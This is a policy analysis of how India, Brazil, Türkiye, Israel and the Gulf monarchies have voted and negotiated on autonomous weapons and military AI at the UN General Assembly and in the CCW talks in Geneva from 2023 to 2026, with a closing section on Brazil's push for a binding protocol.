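# Middle powers and nonaligned states in AI arms control: India, Brazil, Türkiye, Israel and the Gulf states

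## What is being negotiated, and what makes a state pivotal

AI arms control is the attempt by governments to agree on limits for artificial intelligence that could kill people or shift the military balance between states. Its two main subjects are autonomous weapons and frontier AI. Autonomous weapons, which the UN calls "lethal autonomous weapons systems", can select and attack targets once activated, without a further human decision for each attack. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build these models for ordinary customers, but armed forces and intelligence services can use them too. The United States, China and Russia have not agreed on binding limits for either, so attention has turned to less powerful governments: India, Brazil, Türkiye, Israel and the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar,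 Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman).

Some of these governments sell armed drones, some buy them, and Brazil wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Whether any of them can change the outcome depends first on where states negotiate and how each forum makes decisions.

### The weapons convention and the missing forum for frontier AI

Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The treaty contains general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, these cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols to join and may decline the others. Supporters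 of a protocol on autonomous weapons point to the one on blinding lasers, because states adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon in war. The UN's official record of membership, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, lists 128 parties.

Members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017. The group is open to every member, so in practice it consists of diplomats accompanied by lawyers and military officers. It agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. In 2023 the members gave it the narrower job of formulating, "by consensus", a set of elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase let governments work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty.

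After thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the group finished its work on 4 September 2026 by agreeing a set of elements, the building blocks for a future instrument. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed the contents at a preparatory meeting four days later, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, affirm that the law of armed conflict applies, require human judgment and control, and address risk reduction and accountability. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

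States weakened the draft to reach agreement. In its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called the draft report's elements a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but named two large gaps. The draft had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and it had lost an earlier clause limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Austria's delegate complained in September that a few delegations had forced further deletions in the final week. In November the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

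Frontier AI has no such forum. The convention lets members propose new protocols on "other categories of conventional weapons" (English text in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1984), but a general-purpose model that writes software and drafts letters is hard to describe as a category of weapon. Other bodies do not limit AI capabilities. The Council of Europe's AI convention, open for signature since 2024, protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law but excludes national defence. The AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi ended in political declarations without legal force. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI and an annual dialogue to discuss it.

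One obstacle to serious negotiations on AI models is that they would need authorisation from the governments whose companies lead the field, and the United States told the UN in 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. There is also a technical obstacle, because negotiators would first have to decide whether to limit the computing power used in training, the abilities a finished model shows in tests, or what its users do with it. Weapons negotiators can at least argue about one act, a machine choosing a target.

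### Consensus in Geneva, majorities in New York

The weapons convention's members decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no member objects. Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns for a treaty, wrote that the practice "allows a single country to block a proposal". Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against.

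A single state can also disrupt procedure by objecting. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that Russia would confirm the rules for that year's annual meeting only if the other members restricted the participation of observers, so the members met informally. The following year's meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will.

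Consensus is a custom more than a written requirement. States adopted the convention without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. Under Article 8, which covers new protocols, a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least eighteen, can have a conference called to consider a proposed protocol. That conference may then agree on protocols "with the full participation of all States represented", adopting them in the same manner as the convention itself. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only referred delegates to Article 8 and did not mention consensus. Panama's delegate suggested in September 2026 that members explore this article as another option. A majority could probably use it to get a conference, but it is much less clear that they could get a protocol. The phrase "the same manner" would reopen the 1980 dispute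 over voting, and any state that rejected majority voting could cite the convention's adoption without a vote as precedent.

The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority, and each of its 193 members has one vote. Disarmament texts pass first through its First Committee. The UN Charter requires two-thirds of those present and voting on important questions, which include recommendations on international peace and security, and a simple majority on the rest. Abstentions do not count as votes. However, the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states. Its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons only "calls upon" the convention's members to work towards completing the elements, "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly can still convene a separate treaty conference, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2022) has urged governments to negotiate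 outside the convention by majority vote.

### Where the United States, Russia and China stand

The procedural fights reflect a dispute about whether international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict that limits how and against whom force may be used, is already enough. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that it is. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The United States praised the agreed elements and asked for several more years to spell out how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice. At the November conference, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), it preferred non-binding norms to treaty prohibitions. China's position is less clear, because it supports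 developing rules inside the convention but for years has supported banning only a narrow class of weapons, ones that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch. Mistrust also makes a common position harder to reach. A drone that waits for an operator's approval before each strike can look identical to one that does not, and China objected in 1981 that the convention "fails to provide for supervision or verification" of violations. But all three governments prefer to keep the talks inside the convention, where each has a veto.

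### Middle powers, nonaligned states and a poor fit

A middle power is a state that cannot set global rules alone but has enough military, economic or diplomatic weight to affect them. A nonaligned state avoids fixed alignment with a great power. Many nonaligned states belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 countries dating from the Cold War, but a state's membership does not always match its behaviour. The table shows how each of the ten governments relates to the movement, NATO (the American-led military alliance), BRICS (a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia and China) and the weapons convention.

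| State | Non-Aligned Movement | NATO | BRICS | Weapons convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Member | No | Founding member | Joined 1984 |
| Brazil | Observer | No | Founding member | Joined 1995 |
| Israel | No | No | No | Joined 1995 |
| Türkiye | No | Member | No; offered partner status in 2024 | Joined 2005 |
| Saudi Arabia | Member | No | Invited in 2023; its answer stayed ambiguous | Joined 2007 |
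| United Arab Emirates | Member | No | Joined 2024 | Joined 2009 |
| Qatar | Member | No | No | Joined 2009 |
| Kuwait | Member | No | No | Joined 2013 |
| Bahrain | Member | No | No | Joined 2016 |
| Oman | Member | No | No | Not a party |

India comes closest to the textbook nonaligned state. It helped found the Non-Aligned Movement and speaks of strategic autonomy, meaning a government's freedom to choose its own partners, weapons and technology. But its nuclear weapons and its population, the world's largest, make it an awkward fit among the middle powers. Brazil, which often speaks for developing countries, is only an observer in the movement. Israel depends on American arms and diplomatic protection and is not meaningfully nonaligned. Türkiye is a treaty ally of the United States, but it abstained, as China did, when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2025. The Gulf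 monarchies belong to the movement, but Bahrain hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet and Qatar hosts a very large American air base. Bahrain and Oman are also small for middle powers, even if their money or location gives them influence.

The labels have some procedural weight in Geneva. Members of the movement act there as a formal group, and the 2025 annual meeting decided that a member should be nominated as president of the 2026 review conference, as the chair recalled in a United Nations (2026) transcript, but a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided. UNODA also warns that the convention's groups differ in membership from similarly named groups elsewhere. A government's group memberships are therefore a poor guide to what it wants from a treaty, and its arms industry, enemies and suppliers are better guides.

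### Blocking, brokering and joining

A state is pivotal if its choice changes the result, whether by blocking a decision, brokering one that would otherwise fail, or joining a regime that would have little effect without it.

A state's power to block a measure depends almost entirely on the forum. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that the Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. With 170 votes cast, a two-thirds majority required 114, so the resolution would have failed only if at least 51 supporters had voted no instead. Under a simple majority, 79 would have had to switch. Abstaining has less effect because abstentions are left out of the total, and 153 of the 164 supporters would have had to abstain to defeat the resolution. If all ten governments in the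 table had voted no, it would still have passed by at least 157 to 15.

Any one of the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can block the same text in Geneva by objecting to it. India or Bahrain can therefore decide the outcome there, even if its single vote on the same question counts for little in the UN General Assembly in New York that year. Oman is the exception among the ten states. It can vote in the General Assembly, but it is not a party to the convention, so it can at most observe in Geneva and cannot block a text.

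A state's veto matters less, though, when another state is already using one. Suppose each of the other 127 members were 99 per cent likely to consent to a treaty text, independently of one another. The chance that all of them would consent is 0.99 to the power of 127, about 28 per cent, and only then would the last state's objection change the outcome. Independence is a crude assumption, and as long as Russia is certain to object, the chance is zero for every other state. Neither India's support nor its opposition could have decided whether a negotiating mandate was adopted in November 2026. Quiet governments are also hard to read, because one that dislikes a treaty can stay silent behind Russia and the United States without diplomatic consequences. Its position will be tested only if the great powers stop objecting.

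When a veto has an effect, it usually changes the wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a treaty advocate, describes how Russian objections in November changed "negotiate" to "elaborate". A blocking state can therefore get much of what it wants and still join the final consensus.

Brokering means finding terms that both sides will accept, though neither would have accepted them from the other. The broker may chair the talks, as in den Bosch did when he turned governments' proposals into a single text in 2024 and revised it for two and a half years. Or it may offer a design that lets each side claim something, as Switzerland did when it said it was open to combining legally binding and politically binding parts. JURIST reports that Brazil belonged to the seven-state group that led the push for a binding protocol. Sponsoring that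 proposal made Brazil an advocate for one side. To count as a broker, it would have to win over a government that had been refusing, and the evidence would be a change in both that government's position and the text. Even a skilled broker can achieve only limited results here, because under consensus the final text can go no further than the most reluctant member allows. Austria accepted the September elements even though its delegate said they fell well below his country's expectations.

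A binding protocol is a treaty text attached to the convention, and even after it is adopted, it has legal force only for states that accept it. India and Brazil have accepted all five existing protocols. By UNODA's list, Israel and Türkiye have accepted the protocols on undetectable fragments, mines and blinding lasers, but not those on incendiary weapons and explosive remnants of war. Either state could allow a protocol on autonomous weapons to be adopted and then decline to be bound by it.

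The convention's drafters wrote in its preamble that they wanted all states to join, "especially the militarily significant States". By that measure, states' votes do not carry equal weight. When a country that makes and exports armed drones accepts a rule, it brings its factories, its customers and its own forces under that rule. A country with none of these adds mostly its signature. Large buyers fall somewhere in between, since they can refuse to buy what the rule forbids, and sellers who want their business may have to take the rule into account.

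This third kind of influence does not depend on the consensus rule. Willing states could negotiate a breakaway treaty, outside the forum where consensus failed, without permission from Türkiye or Israel, but its rules would not cover Turkish and Israeli weapons until those governments signed.

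## Votes and talks on autonomous weapons, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have taken positions on autonomous weapons in two main places. In New York, they vote each autumn on a General Assembly resolution, and the UN publishes how each state voted. In Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agree texts by consensus, so there is no list of supporters and opponents. The votes are better evidence of what a government will say openly, because the Geneva texts show only what it was willing to let pass.

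### The General Assembly resolutions

Each resolution goes through two votes. The First Committee, which includes every UN member, votes on a draft in October or November. The full Assembly, known as the plenary, then votes on the committee's text, usually in December. The totals rarely match because attendance differs.

| Vote | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|
| Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164–5–8 |
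| Plenary, 22 December 2023 | 152 in favour |
| Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161–3–13 |
| Plenary, 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 |
| Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156–5–8 |
| Plenary, 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 |
| Committee, October 2026 | 163 in favour |

Mixing committee and plenary totals can produce a false trend. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, welcomed the rise from 152 votes in the 2023 plenary to 166 a year later. Over the same period, support in the committee fell from 164 to 161. Attendance probably explains much of the movement. The post lists five states, including Botswana and Grenada, that voted yes only in the 2024 plenary. In the five votes with complete counts, between 90 and 93 per cent of participating states voted in favour, so support has been roughly flat.

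Individual states' positions have changed more. The table below shows how the seven governments most relevant here voted in one roll call a year. The other three Gulf monarchies, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman, voted yes in both 2024 and 2025.

| State | Committee, 2023 | Plenary, 2024 | Committee, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
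| Qatar | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| United Arab Emirates | Abstained | Yes | Yes |

For 2023, the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists only the opponents and abstainers, so Brazil and Qatar appear as "yes or absent". The later columns come from the full roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

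The 2023 resolution was the Assembly's first on autonomous weapons. It only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, but India voted against it, alongside Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia. Before the final vote, members voted separately on eleven provisions, and these votes show India's objections more clearly than the final one. India cast the only vote against a paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons, and the only vote against one about a possible arms race and the spread of such weapons to armed groups.

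India's vote on the international law paragraph does not show that it thinks the law of armed conflict does not apply to autonomous weapons. That paragraph also named human rights law, and India voted against another paragraph that cited a Human Rights Council resolution. India may have objected to the human rights language, although that would not explain its vote on the arms race.

In 2023 Russia objected mainly to the forum. Its delegate called the convention's expert group the sole ideal place for the subject and warned that the resolution would fragment the discussion. The American delegate supported the text but said her government would not back a parallel process. Even a request for a report therefore raised the question of whether states were trying to move the subject from Geneva to New York.

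The 2024 resolution came closer to doing so. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the resolution scheduled talks in New York open to every state, including those outside the weapons convention. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* records that the Assembly also reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot be used lawfully. India moved from opposition to abstention that year, and the United Arab Emirates from abstention to support.

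The fifteen states that abstained in 2024 included India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, as well as China and Iran. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, which are all either at war with Russia or worried about it, also abstained. It is hard to think of a single motive that would explain both Iran's abstention and Estonia's. An abstention shows that a government was unwilling to support or oppose the text, but its reasons have to be found in other evidence.

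The 2025 resolution turned back towards Geneva, calling on the convention's members to finish the set of elements, though it also encouraged further exchanges among all states. India voted for it in the committee after abstaining on two operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants done. India therefore supported the resolution as a whole, with reservations about specific requests in it. The text had also changed, so it is difficult to say how much of the shift in India's vote came from the new wording and how much from a change in its position.

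Israel moved the other way that year, from abstention to opposition. The United States, which had voted yes in 2024, also voted no. The other three opponents in the committee were Russia, Belarus and North Korea. Of the three operative paragraphs put to separate votes, Israel opposed one and abstained on two. Türkiye and Saudi Arabia abstained on all three and on the text as a whole.

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the delegations that explained their votes. Of the seven governments in the table, only India and Israel did so in their own names. Türkiye and Saudi Arabia abstained for the third year in a row, and neither spoke that year to explain why.

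In the plenary that December, Israel, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia repeated their committee votes, and the other four neither opposed the text nor abstained, according to the United Nations. In committee, Brazil, Qatar and the UAE had supported every operative paragraph that went to a separate vote.

The seven have always been overrepresented among the states that oppose or abstain, though fewer of them do so each year. They accounted for five of the thirteen opponents and abstainers in the 2023 committee, four of eighteen in the 2024 plenary and three of thirteen in the 2025 committee. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters in October 2026, 163, which is seven more than in the committee a year earlier. The total does not identify the new supporters, so the 2025 roll call is still the better guide to individual governments.

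### Group statements go further than their members

Many governments also speak through groups, whose statements tend to be stronger than their members' votes. The Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group at the UN have both called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar all belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, but not all four voted yes in 2023.

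Three of the four withheld support that year. Of the thirteen states that opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained on it, nine belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement (Belarus, India, Iran, Mali, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the UAE). They are a small share of the membership, and the movement's statements fairly describe what most members want. But the statements poorly reflect the positions of members with large armed forces or difficult neighbours, whose participation would matter most to a treaty.

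The African votes show a milder version of the same pattern. Mali and Niger voted against the resolution in 2023 and for it in 2024. Burundi voted for it in 2024, abstained in the 2025 committee vote and voted against it in the plenary less than a month later. Most other African governments voted in line with the group's statements.

This is partly because of how blocs produce their texts. A member that disagrees with a line in a group statement can let it stand with little consequence, since the statement commits no one to a vote or a signature. Joint statements that each government chooses to sign are better evidence. Brazil has spoken for one such group of 47 states in the Geneva talks. Even these statements usually reflect the wishes of the governments that drafted them, and some signatories say less when they speak alone. A state's own votes and statements therefore deserve more weight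 than those of the groups it belongs to.

### The separate track on military AI

Besides autonomous weapons, armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence, plan supplies and suggest targets to human commanders, none of which requires a machine that chooses and strikes a target by itself. Governments have set up a second, less demanding set of talks on military AI as a whole, and some of the seven behave differently there.

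The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of conferences called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a call to action that about sixty governments endorsed, including the United States and China. About sixty also endorsed the "blueprint for action" from the Seoul meeting in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the closing declaration, and the United States and China did not. Israel attended the Hague conference but did not endorse its text. India endorsed neither the Hague text nor the Seoul one.

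The United States started its own initiative in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It lists voluntary practices, such as training the people who use military AI, testing systems for their intended purpose and keeping the ability to switch them off. More than fifty governments have endorsed it, including Israel, Türkiye and Bahrain. Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar have not.

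That list differs considerably from the UN votes. Israel and Türkiye, which have never voted for the autonomous weapons resolution, endorsed the American declaration, while Brazil, which wants a treaty, did not. States may have endorsed the declaration partly because Washington asked them to, since Israel and Türkiye both have close military ties to the United States. A voluntary declaration also costs a drone manufacturer much less than a ban would. Both explanations could be true, and the endorsements alone are not enough to tell which mattered more.

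The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken the wider subject of military AI to the General Assembly, where the plenary adopted their resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss a report by the Secretary-General and possible next steps. Israel, the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, and Saudi Arabia abstained.

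Türkiye had supported the military AI text in committee, although it always abstains on autonomous weapons. It therefore does not seem to object to the UN discussing military AI in general. Its hesitation concerns rules for weapons that select their own targets, or the process for making those rules. India also supported the military AI text, after abstaining on some of its provisions. Brazil and Qatar voted yes, and the committee's roll call shows no vote by the UAE. Unlike Türkiye, Saudi Arabia is cautious on both subjects.

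Israel's opposition is the most consistent of all. On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. Israel voted against it, as did the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Israel opposed all three of the Assembly's texts on AI and weapons that day.

### How the expert group reached agreement

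While the Assembly was voting, the expert group in Geneva was working through a draft text by its chair, Robert in den Bosch. The group met for two five-day sessions a year. Its 2023 mandate had asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it did not, and it used all the remaining time. The final session opened on 31 August 2026, eleven weeks before the review conference that would receive the result.

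The group agreed the set of elements by consensus on 4 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, dates the agreement to 5 September and describes the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The description of a lethal autonomous weapon system is one of the more useful parts of the result, because a rule cannot do much until governments agree what it covers. Iran had given the lack of a clear definition as a reason for abstaining in New York in 2023. The result also includes a duty of human judgment and control over a weapon's use, and provisions on risk reduction and accountability that cover what states should do before a weapon enters service and after something goes wrong.

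The group's deletions in the last week matter at least as much. It removed requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability, as well as clearer wording on which weapons would be prohibited. For a drone that circles an area and attacks any radar it detects, reliability is how often it hits a radar and not something else. Predictability is whether the commander can foresee what the drone will do in a particular place, for example if a nearby civilian airport is using radar. Traceability is whether investigators can work out afterwards why the drone attacked what it did.

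Engineers can test for all three to some degree, and a buyer or an inspector could ask to see the results. A duty to exercise "judgment and control" is much easier to meet on paper. The deletions therefore removed the text's most concrete demands on governments and companies that build autonomous weapons. States can still read the general law as requiring a predictable weapon, and many do, but others can now reply that the group considered saying so and dropped the language.

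The loss of clearer prohibitions has a similar effect. Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. A vague ban leaves each government to decide which of its own weapons are prohibited.

It is less clear who asked for the cuts. Austria's delegate blamed a few delegations. Judging by governments' public positions, Russia is an obvious candidate, because its delegate argued at the same meeting that no new restrictions were necessary. The United States is another, since it preferred to spell out how existing law applies. But a government's general reluctance does not prove that it asked for a given deletion, and a text adopted by consensus does not show who requested each change. It is also uncertain whether India, Israel or Türkiye wanted the same words removed, since they could have stayed silent and let Russia or the United States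 object.

The agreement showed that states that vote against a resolution in New York do not always block agreement in Geneva. In December 2025, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against a resolution asking the convention's members to complete the elements. Nine months later, none of the three blocked them. This was a small concession, because the text had become weaker by then and accepting it committed nobody to a treaty, but any of the three could have refused.

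### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a conference about every five years to review the whole treaty and decide what to work on next. The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, with Julien Thöni presiding. Its main task was to decide what would follow the expert group's expired mandate.

Procedural disputes took up time at the start. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and later sought changes to the draft report, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The advocacy organisation UNA-UK said the objections pushed the first day's discussion into an informal format. Russia had used much the same method at the convention's annual meeting in 2024.

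The proposals on the table differed in two respects, the legal force of the eventual text and the time allowed for writing it.

| Who | What they wanted | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Open negotiations | Binding |
| Peru | A protocol within two years | Binding |
| European Union (observer) | An "ambitious negotiating mandate" | Left open |
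| United States | Five years of further work by consensus | Non-binding |
| Russia | No restrictions for now, as premature | None |
| **Adopted on 21 November** | **Two years to "elaborate" an instrument** | **Undecided** |

Of the seven governments, only Brazil co-sponsored the proposal for binding negotiations. None of the other six blocked the final decision, although any of them could have.

The talks ran past their scheduled end on Friday 20 November into early Saturday. Thöni then told reporters that the members had agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He said the work should establish which weapons existing humanitarian law forbids and which lawful ones states could regulate. This repeats the two-part design and returns the question of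 prohibitions to the experts, who had left it vague in September.

Reports differ on who weakened the mandate. Thöni said that "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate". The treaty advocate Magnus Løvold attributed the change to Russia. Arab News' version of the Associated Press report, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributes it to opposition from Russia, while CNA's version, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributes it to opposition from both Russia and the United States. No account names India, Israel, Türkiye or a Gulf state as the cause, although Thöni's "some countries" could include states that objected less publicly.

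Stop Killer Robots called the result "a watered-down mandate", and Human Rights Watch called it disappointing. Their complaint is reasonable, but the word "instrument" probably weakens the Geneva mandate more than the substitution of "elaborate" for "negotiate". In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty five years later. It knew from the start that it was writing a treaty. The experts in Geneva do not know whether they are writing one, because an "instrument" can be a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines.

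The compromise sets a short timetable, as treaty supporters wanted, and does not say whether the text will be legally binding, as opponents wanted. The two-year timetable helps supporters somewhat because it leaves less room for delay than the five-year American one. The omission helps opponents more, because they can take part in all of the drafting and still refuse at the end to make the text binding.

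The conference's draft final report includes the estimated costs of the expert group's work in 2027 and puts autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of a 2028 meeting of the convention's members. By then, governments will have to decide what legal force the instrument will have or extend the mandate again, and either decision will need consensus.

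## Brazil: binding rules now, within the weapons convention

Brazil has wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons for longer than most governments. In 2018 it joined Austria and Chile in proposing that the weapons convention's members negotiate a binding instrument, and it chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023.

### The September statement

Brazil made its fullest recent case on 8 September 2026, four days after the expert group agreed the set of elements. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate called the text a breakthrough because it recognised that control and human judgment are central to lawful use and listed measures to put both into practice. The delegate said that, despite its shortcomings, the text was "a firm foundation for future negotiations".

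Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a paper of options for what could come next, including simply renewing the group's mandate to deliberate. Brazil's delegate called that "not an acceptable outcome" and said that if members extended the group, they should tell it to negotiate a new, legally binding protocol. The delegate called the convention the best path to meaningful rules but added that the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed", which was the closest Brazil came to suggesting it might seek rules outside the convention.

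Brazil also regretted the loss of the wording on reliability, predictability and traceability and of the clearer prohibitions. It made a more pointed legal complaint that the final version did not recognise a ban on weapons "whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited", which Brazil regards as existing law. The "limited" part is hard to dispute, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits attacks by means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. That rule does not use the word "anticipated", so an opponent could call that part new law. Brazil is a party to the protocol. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are not, although they accept some of its rules as customary law.

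The final text keeps a weaker form of predictability. According to the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, its risk measures rest on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood". He had softened similar wording on 3 September because, he said, an actual understanding is difficult to ensure. A manufacturer could arguably meet the softer version by supplying a good manual, even if the commander who launches the weapon has never read it.

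Brazil had tried to stop the cuts. At that 3 September meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate said the latest draft was "already a landing zone" and further dilution "would be untenable". The chair had just removed a paragraph that Austria said covered manufacturing, among other things. Some governments had objected that its "shall" was treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Brazil regretted the loss but left the issue to future work.

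More cuts followed. The language on reliability seems to have survived until that meeting, because Armenia's delegate praised it there, but the report the group adopted about a day and a half later did not contain it. Brazil joined the consensus anyway, which was probably sensible, since an objection would have left the group with no text. But joining also showed the governments that wanted the cuts that they could ignore a Brazilian warning with little consequence.

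### A broad coalition for a vague request

Brazil's main achievement as a coalition builder is a joint statement, which Brazil (2025) says it drafted with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) had the support of 39 parties, including Brazil, and three observers. Two months later, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a version as a working paper for 42 parties and two observers. Counts of the group vary, and the highest is 47. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) gives 46, apparently by adding four newcomers to the September total, although Malawi and Samoa are missing from the working paper's list.

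Who supports the working paper matters more than the exact number of supporters. They include seventeen NATO members, among them France and Germany, and Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, makes drones and has a long-running territorial dispute with India. Stop Killer Robots notes that some supporters have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Britain has called the convention its preferred forum but did not join them, and the campaign group Article 36 complained about this in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. India, Israel, Türkiye and the six Gulf monarchies are not on the list of supporters either.

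Brazil's coalition became this broad partly because the paper is less demanding than Brazil's own position. The paper's supporters call the chair's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" but don't say whether the instrument should be legally binding. Brazil calls for a legally binding one in its separate paper. The difference allowed more cautious governments to sign, but it also let them settle for less later, and by September 2026 some were doing so. France's delegate said the next mandate could be to negotiate but offered to work towards whatever mandate could win consensus. Germany's delegate spoke only of "advancing and deepening" the group's work.

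| Date | Initiative | Supporters | Legal force sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Belén Communiqué | More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states | Binding |
| 2023 | Draft sixth protocol | 14 states, not including Brazil | Binding |
| November 2025 | Joint working paper | 42 parties and 2 observers | Not specified |
| November 2026 | Proposal to open negotiations | 7 parties, including Brazil | Binding |

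The last row exaggerates the decline, because a proposal usually has fewer sponsors than supporters, and many more than seven governments want a treaty. But Norway and Switzerland, which had helped Brazil draft the joint statement, did not sponsor the binding proposal. Switzerland probably held back because it was presiding over the conference. Norway's decision is harder to explain, especially since the philanthropic funder Lex International had named Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leaders of the push for negotiations, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

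### Latin America and the Belén Communiqué

In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference in Belén, near its capital, on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. More than thirty governments from Latin America and the Caribbean issued a communiqué there, the first regional declaration in the campaign for a treaty. They called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument that would prohibit some weapons and regulate others, and they wanted people to keep meaningful control over the use of force. The communiqué is not legally binding, but it gave diplomats from small foreign ministries an agreed regional position.

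Brazil supported this effort but did not lead it at first. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a complete draft protocol from fourteen states, nine of them Latin American. Brazil was not a sponsor, but it was chairing the group that year, and chairs usually avoid promoting national drafts. Brazil had also worked separately at the 2021 review conference. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists one statement by thirteen states, including Argentina, Peru and Uruguay, and another by Brazil, Chile and Mexico.

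The two groups have largely merged since then. Eight of the nine Latin American sponsors of the draft protocol also support Brazil's working paper. The exception is Argentina, most likely because Javier Milei, who became president in December 2023, moved its foreign policy much closer to Washington's. Regional declarations can therefore lose a large member when a government changes.

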